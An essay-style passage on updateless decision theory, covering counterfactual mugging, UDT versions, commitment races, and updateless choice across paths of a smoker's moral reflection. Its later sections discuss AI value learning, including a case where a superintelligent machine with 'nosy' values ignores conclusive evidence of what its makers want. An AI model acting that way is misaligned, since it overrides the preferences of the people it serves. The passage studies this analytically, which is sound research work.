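The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The player first hears about the game when Omega tells her that the coin has landed tails. She will never meet Omega again.

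An updateful player starts from what she now knows. The coin landed tails, so paying would leave her $100 poorer than refusing, and she refuses. An updateless player compares the policies of paying and refusing as they looked before the toss.

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateless player hands over the $100. Like the updateful player, she wants more money and knows that the coin came up tails and that she will never see the $10,000. They disagree only about whether the decision should still take into account what would have happened if the coin had come up heads.

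In other cases the updateless player keeps her money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who can predict the behaviour of an AI system that trades shares. He has written a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an updateful system pays, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus. A system with a policy of refusing never receives the demand and loses nothing.

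An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. As each ball comes out, an agent states the probability that it is red, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the right colour. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. An updateful agent would give the same numbers. The two agents can act differently when an act after one observation affects what happens in a world where the agent observed something else.

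### Choosing outputs and choosing policies

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai treats the agent as a program S. It receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, which runs S at certain points, and the agent may be unsure which of many possible programs the world is. For each output it could return, the agent works out how all these programs would run. It then chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

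The agent never deletes the programs that conflict with X. It can ignore those that its output doesn't affect, but the others keep their original weights. In counterfactual mugging, nobody asks the agent for money in the heads world, but that world stays in the sum because it contains Omega's prediction of what the agent would do if asked.

This first version, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses an output for one input at a time, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, gives an example. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the coin shows heads, and the agent thinks it 90% likely that it would have taken $10 on tails, whatever it does now. The expected value of taking $10 is 0.9 × $10 = $9,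 and that of taking $20 is 0.1 × $20 = $2, so it takes $10. It would reason the same way on tails, so its prediction is correct, and it gets $10 when it could have had $20.

Dai had assumed that picking the best output for each input would amount to picking the best policy, as he explains in a passage quoted in the discussion of *UDT1.01* (2024). In 2010 he corrected this with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

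EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, which assigns an output to every possible input. E is one complete account of how the possible world programs might run. U(E) is the utility of their running that way, and M(f, E) is the probability, judged before any input arrives, that they will do so if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest sum over all E, without using the input X that it actually received. It then returns f*(X), the output that f* assigns to X.

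With the coin, an agent has four possible policies. Taking $20 on both sides yields $20, taking $10 on both sides yields $10, and the two mixed policies yield nothing. An agent using UDT 1.1 therefore takes $20.

The difficult term is M. If the agent's program refuses to pay on tails, then "this program pays on tails" is mathematically false, and the agent has to work out what would follow if it were true. Dai assumed that the agent has some kind of mathematical intuition for this and called the problem open. Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to replace the intuition by having the agent look for a proof that a given policy leads to a good outcome. But in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so anyone who can prove that a simple program never chooses a certain option can also prove that its choosing that option would lead to the best possible outcome. Soares and Fallenstein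 found no fully satisfactory way around such problems, and the LessWrong entry, last edited in 2025, still lists work on reasoning about uncertain mathematical facts as unfinished.

No real agent could compare every policy for every possible input. Dai's later UDT2, which he wrote down in 2011 and published in *UDT2 and Against UD+ASSA* (2019), accounts for limited computing time. An agent using UDT2 chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so.

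A prisoner's dilemma prompted UDT2. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two agents play it using UDT 1.1, and one has far more time to think. While working out the consequences of its options, that agent may simulate the other and discover what it will do. It then takes that choice as given and defects. Under UDT2, the agent with less time could quickly turn itself into a simple program that cooperates only if its opponent turns into the same program before a deadline. An opponent that simulates it will discover this and do best by turning into that program too. Dai thought this was the most promising repair when he wrote it down, but by 2019 he was not very happy with it.

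The name UDT2 now also refers to a simpler procedure. The agent goes back to some earlier state of knowledge, spends a limited time looking for a policy that seems good given that knowledge, and applies the policy to what it knows now.

### Reflective consistency

The main argument for paying Omega is that even an updateful player would want to commit herself to paying if she were told about the game before the toss. She would calculate that being a payer is worth $4,950 and being a refuser is worth nothing, so she would gladly sign a contract that fines her $1,000 for refusing. If she were a program, she would rewrite her own code so that she paid. Without such a commitment, she refuses once she sees tails. Her way of deciding is not reflectively consistent, because she would use it to choose a different one. An updateless player would pay without the contract.

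Soares and Fallenstein show that an updateful agent won't completely turn itself into an updateless one, so someone may still need to build an updateless agent. They consider agents that follow causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, which judges each act only by what it causes. Such an agent would rewrite itself to do well in games that begin after the rewriting. But suppose the researcher with the virus has already stolen a copy of the agent's original code and bases his prediction on that. Nothing the agent does now can change the copy, so it sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, and the researcher can still exploit it.

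The same thing happens with Omega if its prediction comes from a scan of the player's brain. The LessWrong entry points out that a causal agent asked to commit itself after the scan will decline, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin. So wanting to be consistent from now on supports only the commitments the agent still has time to make. UDT also requires the agent to honour commitments it would have wanted to make earlier but had no opportunity to make.

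### Paying when one has already lost

Many people find it absurd to give away $100 for nothing, and Nesov acknowledges that it seems so. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly objects to a close relative of UDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He considers a game with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz grants that most people who take only one box become millionaires, while most who take both leave with $1,000. He still thinks that taking both is rational, since it certainly yields $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being irrational, so their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

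A commenter on Nesov's post replied that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays on tails had better pay when tails comes up. This argument is convincing for someone designing a machine, because the designer chooses a policy before the coin lands. It is less convincing for the player, who may agree that it would have been good to be a payer and still ask why that gives her a reason to pay now.

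*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the payment as cooperation with one's past self, which is a consideration from outside decision theory. This leaves the recommendations unchanged but makes them seem less strange, because people are used to keeping promises that have become inconvenient. Another commenter on Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. A company has two $100 lottery tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Several readers agreed that they would owe him the money, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that Bob is a friend who may do you more favours, whereas Omega will never return.

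A player could also consistently care only about the world she is actually in. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, the $10,000 she might have won has no value to her. To call her mistaken, a defender of UDT has to claim that she should still care about possibilities she has ruled out, which is partly a claim about what to value.

### Which prior, and from when

Another commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to everyone else. Suppose a player has a box from which No-mega will emerge with probability p, and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If p is 0.2, paying is worth $3,960 and refusing $2,000. If p is 0.5, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000.

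Two players start with different values of p, one at 0.2 and the other at 0.5. In both cases, Omega comes out of the box and the coin lands tails. Both players now know for certain that they have not met No-mega, but under UDT the first should pay and the second should refuse. Unlike most people who start with different opinions and gather evidence, these two may agree about every fact in front of them and still act differently, because the possibilities they have ruled out keep their original weights.

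Some readers replied that No-mega is irrelevant, because somebody who meets Omega has excellent evidence that Omega exists and none that No-mega does. But the player gets this evidence only when she meets Omega, so the reply works only if she chooses her policy from a starting point that already includes it. If the starting point is later still and includes the result of the toss, she should refuse to pay. UDT therefore needs both a prior and a starting point, and its formula doesn't specify either.

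Dai's original post contains a different answer. He introduces the probabilities of the possible worlds as part of a way to represent the agent's preferences about all of them. A player with p at 0.5 would then be someone who gives equal weight to what happens in No-mega's world and in Omega's. On this reading, her prior can't be mistaken the way a forecast can, but she doesn't know it if she doesn't know her own preferences.

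### Commitment races

An agent that decides from an early standpoint may face others that do the same. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets the worse result.

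The agent could try to avoid this problem by committing to 9 before it predicts what its opponent will do. But if the opponent does the same, the demands add up to 18 and both get nothing. Each player gains by settling its policy before it takes account of the other's, so each has a reason to decide sooner and with less knowledge. In this situation, called a commitment race, two agents could bind themselves to incompatible demands, or to threats that they would have dropped after a moment's thought.

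UDT 1.1 offers no protection, because it makes every decision from the least informed standpoint. Its defenders can reply that extreme ignorance has drawbacks too. A policy chosen by someone who knows almost nothing has to cover almost every situation, so it will probably suit the actual one badly, and other agents may be unable to work out what it implies. It may be better to decide from a standpoint only slightly less informed than the present one, and to limit the policy to the near future. UDT2 could in principle find such a balance, since an agent using it also chooses when to stop thinking. But Dai's account of UDT2 is a sketch and doesn't prove that two such agents would avoid a clash.

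### A utility function fixed in advance

In the formula for EU(f), the agent's output can vary with its input X, but its utility function U stays fixed. Dai's agent has U written into its code from the start, separately from anything it will learn. A fixed U is harmless in counterfactual mugging, where a dollar is worth the same on heads as on tails. It is also part of UDT's appeal, because an agent that keeps using its original U does not need to guard against an observation changing its goals.

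Dai described translating people's fuzzy preferences into precise ones as a major open problem, and he did not claim to know where a human's U would come from. A commenter on his post added that people can use their preferences but cannot state them in full, and that a machine could apply a full statement if someone could supply it.

Three days before she reached the shop counter, the smoker gave more weight to an evening without cigarettes, and at the counter she gives more to the packet. The player who would have signed the contract before the toss and refuses to pay after it also changed her mind, but she did so because she learned the result. The smoker has learned nothing in the three days, so taking her back to her earlier state of knowledge will not help. The best policy is to abstain if U contains her earlier weights and to buy if it contains her later ones, so somebody has to choose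 between them before UDT can be applied.

Her reflection on whether health should come before daily pleasures is harder still. She cannot treat it like a coin toss, where U gives the value of each outcome, because she is unsure about U itself. Suppose she has visited the ward, ended the week at 0.8, and now asks which policy she should have followed from the start. If she judges by her present values, she will probably endorse the order that produced them. If she goes back to her values on Sunday, she will find that she was undecided. She could include both candidates in U, weighted by their probabilities, but she would first have to put them on a common scale and decide what counts as evidence for each.

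## Choosing one policy for all paths of reflection

On Sunday, before hearing either argument, the smoker doesn't know whether her confidence that health should come first will end the week at 0.8 or at 0.2. She could wait and act on whatever she thinks by Friday. Or she could decide now what she will do in each case, so that the two decisions fit together. Choosing a single policy in advance like this would apply updateless decision theory to reflection.

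The proposal comes from the comments under Carlsmith's August 2024 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* One commenter doubted that coherent extrapolated volition makes sense, because people's moral development depends so much on order and on small accidents. Another replied that path dependence is a problem in practice but not necessarily in principle. The paths someone's reflection could take form a tree, which branches wherever she might hear a different argument or react to it differently. She can map the whole tree and use the map to guide what she does on every branch, instead of trusting the conclusion of whichever branch she happens to follow.

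The map can be useful without being exact or making the branches agree. The branches will share some problems, so what she works out on one may help her on another. If she discovers on one branch that a walk with friends gives her most of what she liked about the evening cigarette, that is worth knowing on all of them.

### Two verdicts and one policy

A constructed example shows what such a map could do. Suppose the smoker's reflection has two equally likely paths. One ends in verdict A, that health should come first, and the other in verdict B, that daily pleasures should. At the end of either path, she can act fully on her verdict, which is worth 10 by that verdict and 0 by the other. Or she can compromise, perhaps by smoking only on Fridays, which is worth 8 by both.

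Suppose also that, by either verdict, what happens on both paths matters. She has four policies to choose from. If she always follows the verdict she reaches, her policy scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 by verdict A, because on the other path she smokes as much as she likes. It also scores 5 by verdict B.

| Policy | Score by verdict A | Score by verdict B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her verdict on both paths | 5 | 5 |
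| Compromise on both paths | 8 | 8 |
| Compromise only if she reaches A | 4 | 9 |
| Compromise only if she reaches B | 9 | 4 |

Compromising on both paths scores 8 by either verdict, while following her verdict on both scores 5. But she won't compromise if she decides separately at the end of each path. Whatever she would do after reaching B, following her verdict after reaching A adds 1 to the score by A, and the same holds with A and B swapped. She faces a prisoner's dilemma with herself, which she can avoid by choosing a single policy for both paths. This is why the proposal uses the map to decide what to do on every branch.

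If she uses each verdict to evaluate only the path on which she reaches it, following her verdict scores 10 and the compromise scores only 8. She can then do no better than act on what she thinks at the time.

The compromise can also be worse by one verdict if the odds are uneven enough. Suppose she has a nine in ten chance of reaching A, and each verdict again judges both paths. Following whichever verdict she reaches now scores 9 by A and 1 by B. The compromise still scores 8 by each, so by verdict A she should refuse it, although it would raise the score by B from 1 to 8. The full compromise is better by verdict A only if her chance of reaching A is less than 0.8. At nine to one, a partial compromise can still raise both scores. If she always compromises after reaching B, and does so a quarter of the time after reaching A, the scores are 9.35 by A and 2.6 by B.

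### What the choice of policy still depends on

The policy she chooses on Sunday depends on which paths the map includes, how likely it makes each one, and the standard she uses to judge policies, not on which argument she happens to hear first on Monday. Her conduct may still differ between the paths, as it does when she follows her verdict on both, but she has accepted that difference in advance.

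Whoever counts the paths can determine the answer, as with averaging over the ends of reflection. If they leave out the path on which she hears the argument for pleasure first, following verdict A scores 10 and there is no other verdict to compromise with. If they include both paths but overestimate the chance of reaching A, they may recommend against a compromise that she would have chosen at the true odds.

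The starting point affects both the list of paths and their weights. If the tree starts on Sunday, the woman already smokes at the start of every path. If it starts when she was fifteen, she may never take up smoking on many of the paths, and the case for cigarettes will carry less weight in any compromise. Choosing the starting point is also difficult because the early steps of reflection may be the most erratic. During those steps, people are still working out rules for revising their other rules, and the order in which they apply them can change where they end up. Starting the tree later means taking the accidental results of those steps as given.

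The standard for judging policies matters even when everyone agrees about the paths and their odds. Suppose the smoker has a 0.85 chance of reaching A and otherwise reaches B. Following her verdict on both paths scores 8.5 by A and 1.5 by B, while the compromise scores 8 by both. If a policy must be acceptable by both verdicts, the compromise fails because it lowers the score by A from 8.5 to 8. If she instead averages the two scores, weighted by how likely she is to reach each verdict, the compromise is better, because following her verdict gets only 0.85 × 8.5 + 0.15 × 1.5 = 7.45.

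She may not have to average over the paths. One familiar argument for maximising expected utility is that people who don't will make choices that conflict with each other. Someone who chooses one policy for her whole life makes only one choice, so it can't conflict with others. She might instead judge each policy by its worst path. If she scores the policies by verdict A, following whichever verdict she reaches scores 0, because she might have reached B, and the compromise scores 8, whatever the odds of reaching each verdict.

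So under the theory she should choose a policy for the whole tree, but the theory includes no method for comparing policies when her verdicts conflict. A commenter under *What is it to solve the alignment problem* said that humanity should not bet the universe on one theory of the nature of value while people are still so uncertain about what value is. The smoker would be making a similar but much smaller bet if she fixed a standard on Sunday and had no way to revise it.

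### Keeping out improper influence

Some paths probably don't belong on the map. The commenter who proposed the map suggested putting a boundary, or membrane, around the person so that only appropriate outside influences could shape the paths that count. The map would presumably include a path on which the smoker hears an honest argument from a friend, but not one on which she takes the tobacco company's course. The boundary shouldn't cut her off from other people altogether, because they open up possibilities she would never have thought of alone.

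Improper influence is an even bigger problem here than in ordinary reflection, because a path can affect what she does without happening. In the example, she may smoke on Fridays after reaching verdict A only because she might have reached verdict B. Suppose she initially has a one in ten chance of reaching B, and a tobacco company's advertising raises it to one in two. Judged by verdict A, the full compromise goes from unacceptable to worthwhile. The company has changed how she lives even on a path where she never sees an advertisement. It might get the same result for less money by persuading whoever draws the map that she was likely to reach B all along.

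The commenter offered respect for a person's autonomy as a clue to where the boundary should go, but did not define it. A rule against any influence meant to change her mind would exclude her doctor as well as the company. If the rule instead allowed whatever she approves of afterwards, it would allow the company's course, since its graduates are grateful. The rule therefore has to include normative assumptions about how people may change one another, much like the baselines that both Carroll and colleagues and Kanwal and Tran needed to judge a machine's influence.

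The boundary may also have to limit access to the map. Someone at the end of one path could look up how she would have reasoned on the others, and what she read might change her conclusion. A smoker at 0.8 who reads in detail how she would have arrived at 0.2 has started on a new path, and the map has to include that one too. If the map describes how she responds to reading it, changing the map changes the responses it has to describe. One way to avoid this would be to tell her only what to do, but then she would have to take the advice on trust.

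### A map that gives advice

The commenter also described a more practical version, in which the person consults an external map. The map shows what she should do in her present situation and how doing it would affect the other possibilities, so she doesn't have to reason updatelessly herself.

This could work because a computation gives the same result wherever it runs. A calculator on Mars and one of a different make on Earth will both give 56 for 7 times 8, although no signal passes between them. Similarly, if the smoker consults the same procedure at the end of either path, it can recommend the compromise on both. The procedure can be much smaller and easier to inspect than a person.

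On the path to A, the smoker would read that she had an equal chance of concluding that pleasures come first. She would also read that the procedure that now allows her cigarettes on Fridays would, on the other path, have had her give them up on the other six days. By verdict A, the benefit of not smoking on those six days outweighs the drawback of smoking on Fridays.

That is true only if she would follow the advice on both paths. Suppose she follows it with probability q after either verdict and otherwise does what her verdict recommends. The score by each verdict is then

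½ × [8q + 10(1 − q)] + ½ × 8q = 5 + 3q

Advice that she follows half the time is worth 6.5, which is still better than 5. But if she follows it only after reaching A, the score judged by A falls to 4, which is lower than A's score for having no map.

A thought experiment about moral reflection imagines a much more detailed map. Someone has a superintelligent adviser that knows many schools of philosophy and can run experiments on emulations of her brain or on models of her younger self. She could learn what she would have come to value if she had met a particular community in Oxford instead of San Francisco, or read the same writers in a different order. She could also study where other people's reflection ended. The adviser is supposed to be neutral between values, but nobody can do philosophy without some method, so it must start with views about what counts as good reasoning. Those views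 would affect which experiments it thought worth running and which it dismissed as showing how people go wrong.

### Whether people could do it

The commenter who had doubted coherent extrapolated volition found updatelessness attractive in theory but thought its problems made it unworkable as a way of dealing with people. One problem was that nobody had described how to implement even a weak version of it in humans, who have limited time to think and cannot read their own source code.

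Suppose the smoker's reflection involves only twenty yes-or-no questions. A complete policy then has to cover 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers. While she works out what to do after each sequence, she will notice things she hadn't planned for, such as a conflict between two of her principles. She could add these discoveries to the tree, but working through the larger tree will lead to more discoveries. A theory of reflection can hardly leave them out, because noticing the consequences of one's own views is a large part of reflection.

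The reply was that maps are useful even when they are much less precise than the territory. With advice from an external map, people also do not need to know their own source code. This seems right for choices like the smoker's, where only two or three large differences between the paths matter. It takes a few lines to record that she might reach either of two verdicts and that one arrangement is nearly as good by both. The reply is less convincing for centuries of moral reflection, where the important branches may depend on arguments nobody has thought of yet. A mapmaker can leave a blank area for these but cannot recommend a compromise with an unknown verdict.

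### Values that refer to oneself

The critic also believed that much of what people value is indexical. Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Two women who each want "my lungs" to be healthy therefore want different things. The critic thought people's values are indexical partly because people perceive the world only through their own sensations, and seem to value some of these for their own sake.

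UDT allows an agent to care more about one person than another, or even more about one copy of itself than another. But these weights must stay the same whatever the agent observes, and an observation can change what an indexical value applies to. Suppose the smoker cares about "the life I am actually living". On Sunday, that could be either path. On Friday she learns that she has reached verdict A, and from then on the phrase covers only that path, so she stops caring about the other one. In the two-verdict example, the compromise wins by 8 to 5 before this change and loses by 10 to 8 after it.

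In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asked how a selfish agent could exist in the first place. He found three possible designs:

- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that no computer could run exactly, is an example.
- The agent's utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, but from the moment of its creation the utility function contains a description of the agent detailed enough to pick it out.
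- The agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The design with the built-in description doesn't fit people, because nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. The designs based on perceptions and on narrowing concern are both more plausible for people, but Dai pointed out that agents of either kind would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they are not reflectively consistent.

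Readers who don't think anyone should pay Omega may not see this as a fault, so Dai gave another example in the comments. A person who cares only about her own pleasure is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, she wants the chooser to pick the two units, since both copies are her future selves. But the chooser will feel only its own pleasure, and if it has the same kind of values, it will take the one unit. She therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent before she is copied.

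The smoker on Sunday is in a similar position, with two possible future selves who will each be tempted to ignore the other. Her case is harder because, if she reaches verdict A and limits herself for the sake of the bargain, the life on the other path will never happen. In the case of the copies, both exist, so the two units of pleasure would go to somebody real.

One reader of Dai's post doubted that selfishness needed a detailed self-description, since an agent can point to itself, much as a computer program can store the position of some data in a file. The stored position refers to the right data even if somebody moves the computer, but on another machine it refers to something else. This explains well how a brain could single out its owner without containing a description of her. It doesn't help much with copying, because each copy would inherit the same pointer, but in each copy it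 would pick out a different person. Similarly, "this life" would refer to a different life at the end of each of two paths of reflection.

Dai then considered what someone should do once she notices that she has selfish values. A machine whose concern narrows with each observation would freeze its current values, because that would serve them best. A person has other options, because people can criticise their own ways of deciding without relying on their current values. She might decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind her values to an earlier point. Or she might keep her present way of deciding because she values not having one that is too alien. Dai did not know which was right.

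If the smoker freezes her values on Friday, she acts on verdict A. If she rewinds them to Sunday, both paths matter to her again and she has a reason to compromise. But she could just as well rewind further. Dai observes that somebody who rewinds her values to before her first observation is no longer selfish. If the smoker went back that far, she would have no more reason to protect her own lungs than a stranger's. Starting early enough would be fair to every path of reflection, but it might leave out much of what she was reflecting on.

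How much this matters depends on how many human values are indexical, which is disputed. On one view, all motivation ultimately comes from innate drives such as pain, hunger and the desire for status, which concern a person's own experience. Others think people can acquire values that make no reference to themselves. If the smoker wants fewer people to die of lung cancer, learning which path she is on does not change what she wants. The proposal suits values like this one better than it suits her enjoyment of an evening cigarette, which she gets only on the path where she smokes it.

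### Changing brains and mixed-up beliefs

The critic also objects that people don't fit UDT, which was designed for an agent that runs the same program in every situation it plans for. Thinking changes the brain, since reward and punishment release chemicals that rearrange its connections throughout life. After a month on the path to A, the smoker's brain differs from the brain she would have had on the path to B, so the two no longer compute quite the same thing. Copying her brain into a computer would not help, because a copy that keeps learning as a brain does will change in the same way, and if the copy doesn't keep learning, it is doubtful whether it still reflects as she would.

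The calculator comparison answers part of this. Only the map's procedure has to be the same on both paths, and a printed page of advice doesn't change as she reads it. But she still has to want to follow the advice. A policy that suits her over a week may be impossible to maintain over thirty years, because by then one of her possible selves may have dismissed it as a strange idea from her youth and stopped following it.

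The critic still doubted whether beliefs and values are separate in people at all, as UDT requires with its fixed utility function. They are easy to separate in an idealised agent such as AIXI, because evidence changes its beliefs but not its goal. The smoker's visit to the ward may change both. She learns how common lung disease is and also comes to care more about avoiding it.

The difference affects what the map should recommend. If she reaches verdict B only because she wrongly believes that a few cigarettes a day are harmless, a compromise that lets her smoke on Fridays gives weight to an error. If she reaches it knowing the risks, no fact will make the paths agree, and a compromise may be the best she can do. Many real cases are a mix of the two. When she says that smoking is the only real rest she gets, she is partly describing how her body reacts and partly saying what she counts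 as rest.

A defender could reply that the map might start as a plain record of what she would do and say on each path, without labels for belief and value. That map would be easier to draw, but it couldn't be used to recommend anything without scores like the 10 and the 8 in the example. Getting those scores from the record would again require inferring a preference from proxy data, now on every branch. The critic accepted that the proposal was meant as a helpful way to think about these questions, and did not claim to have a better one.

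### A coalition of later selves

A related account replaces the fixed utility function with one that the agent has to find in the world. It concerns corrigible agents, which are machines that people can correct. An ordinary optimiser's goal is defined without reference to its surroundings, so if people wanted it to pursue humanity's extrapolated volition, they would have to put the content of modern civilisation, including the people, into the definition. A corrigible agent can be given a much shorter instruction, to work out its goal from the world around it and then pursue that goal. It has a reason to preserve the people and records it learns from, because it needs them to find out what its goal is. But it can never take in the whole world, so it always acts with some uncertainty about its goal.

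This creates a difficulty for updateless reasoning. An agent that returns to an earlier state of knowledge has less information about its goal as well as about everything else. From there, it has to plan for later versions of itself that will have observed different things and may therefore have worked out different goals. On Sunday, a machine that helps the smoker might know only that she is undecided. By Friday, it could have heard her conclude A and be aiming at her health, or have heard her conclude B and be aiming at her pleasures.

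On this account, the Sunday version should treat its possible successors as a coalition. Because they differ in both what they want and what they know, it uses game theory to find an arrangement that suits the successors who will listen to it. Any successor can leave the coalition by ignoring the Sunday version and acting on what it has learned since. The agent is therefore updateless only as far as its successors keep listening to earlier versions, which limits how much weight it gives to a standpoint of almost total ignorance.

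The two-verdict example shows when such a coalition could hold together. At even odds, a successor that judges both paths scores 8 if everyone stays. If one successor leaves while the other keeps compromising, the one that leaves scores 9 and the other scores 4. The Sunday version can address this by recommending the compromise to each successor only if the other would accept it too. A successor that leaves then scores 5, so both have a reason to stay. At nine to one, the A successor scores 9 by leaving and 8 by staying, so it will leave unless the Sunday version offers it better terms, such as the arrangement in which it compromises only a quarter of the time. A successor that cares only about its own path scores 10 by leaving, so it will leave whatever terms it is offered.

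Allowing the machine to abandon the agreement also gives the smoker some protection from her ignorance on Sunday. If she learns something on the ward that makes the agreed Friday cigarettes seem intolerable, the machine can stop treating the agreement as binding. But it can do the same if a week of tobacco advertising changes her mind. To allow the first and not the second, somebody would have to decide beforehand which changes of mind to respect.

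## Whether an updateless agent can learn values

An updateless agent chooses a policy without updating on its observations, but it normally keeps its current utility function. For example, an agent using the simpler version of UDT2 evaluates policies from an earlier state of knowledge, but using its current utility function. One critic on LessWrong found this suspicious, asking how an agent that goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is could still know what it cares about.

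The question is awkward for anyone who learns her values, as the smoker does, because she can't judge from Sunday's standpoint while keeping the conviction she has on Friday.

### Choosing a rule for learning values

The critic first suggested that the earlier agent should choose a policy P together with a value-learning rule V, which takes in whatever the agent later knows and returns a utility function. The earlier agent would pick the pair in which P does best according to the utility functions V returns, averaged over the situations it expects to meet.

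The critic soon withdrew this suggestion without giving a reason. One flaw is that an agent free to choose V will choose one that is easy to satisfy. It could rig the process once, at the start, by pairing a policy of buying cigarettes every evening with a rule that the smoker wants cigarettes whatever she says or does, and it would get a perfect score.

In the revised version, the agent goes back to earlier preferences, U′, as well as an earlier state of knowledge. U′ includes meta-preferences about how its values should change, and the agent picks the P and V that are best by U′. If on Sunday the smoker wants to hear both sides before making up her mind, a rule that lets the first argument decide will score badly, and so will a rule that ignores her. This blocks the cheat, but it brings back a fixed utility function, only an earlier one. If U′ doesn't cover some question she has never considered,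 it gives her no reason to prefer one way of learning the answer to another.

A commenter replied that UDT needed no revision. Once somebody has supplied V, the agent can treat its output as another observation and choose the policy that maximizes the number U. It would want puppies or apples only because it learned that they raise U. This is mathematically correct, since a policy can already respond to any observation. But the same commenter thought it described people poorly, because they build up their values slowly while their concepts and ways of planning are also changing. V could be as general as "run a copy of me thinking about ethics", and everything difficult about forming values would then be hidden inside V. For the smoker, V is the reflection process F, which somebody still has to specify.

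The commenter also worried that such an agent would end up serving whichever values are easiest to satisfy. Suppose lollipops are easy to make in one possible world and paperclips in another. An agent discovers that it wants paperclips but lives in the world where lollipops are easy to make. Someone who wants lollipops then tells the agent that he had committed to giving it all his resources if paperclips had been the easy thing to make, provided that it would do the same for him here. UDT recommends that the agent hand over its resources. The critic accepted that result, but thought it would be crazy to make the same deal with somebody who wanted pain and pointed out how easy pain was to produce. Whether UDT recommends such a deal depends on the prior, and neither of them claimed to know the right prior.

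### Puppies and rainbows

An example in *Geometric UDT* (2025), by Abram Demski, who works on decision theory for AI, shows when an updateless agent fails to learn values. People have narrowed human values down to two hypotheses, puppies and rainbows, which they consider equally likely. They then switch on a superintelligent machine that can find out within three seconds which hypothesis is true. If the rainbow hypothesis is true, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If the puppy hypothesis is true, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. Filling the universe with the wrong thing is worth nothing.

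The machine chooses its policy before the three seconds are up. The best policy depends on whether each hypothesis assigns value only to events in the world where that hypothesis is true, or equally to events in both possible worlds.

| Policy | Expected value if only one's own world counts | Expected value if both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
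| Make what people in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people in that world don't value | 0 | 95 |

If people care only about what happens in their own world, an updateless agent's best policy is to find out what they value and produce it. The agent then behaves exactly as if it were learning their values, even though it never updates.

When both worlds count equally, the best policy is to make rainbows everywhere. In the puppy world, making puppies adds ½ × 90 = 45 to the machine's expected score. Making rainbows adds ½ × 100 = 50, because rainbows made in the puppy world also have value under the rainbow hypothesis. Reading everything people have ever written about their love of puppies would not change either number.

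A much weaker concern for the other world can have the same effect. Let n be the weight that each hypothesis gives to the world where it is false, from 0 for none to 1 for equal weight. In the puppy world, rainbows add 50n, so they win only if n is above 0.9. But if people had started out 99% sure of rainbows, puppies would add 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, and rainbows would add 0.99 × 100 × n = 99n. Any n above about 0.0091 would then make the machine ignore conclusive evidence that its makers wanted puppies.

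### Values that reach into other worlds

Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbours", a name he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. They may seem to make no sense, because a utility function scores a world by what is in it, and the rainbow world isn't in the puppy world.

His answer is that one world can contain information about another. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of what the machine would have done in the rainbow world, and a utility function can assign value to the simulated outcome. Even without a simulation, mathematics contains descriptions of both worlds, or at least good approximations to them. The Game of Life, for example, is a mathematical grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. Anyone who cares what happens to its patterns, and not just to those on an actual screen, has nosy values. Values can also become nosy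 through beliefs. If Omega creates or destroys puppies here according to what it predicts the machine would do in the rainbow world, people who want puppies here have a reason to care about the prediction.

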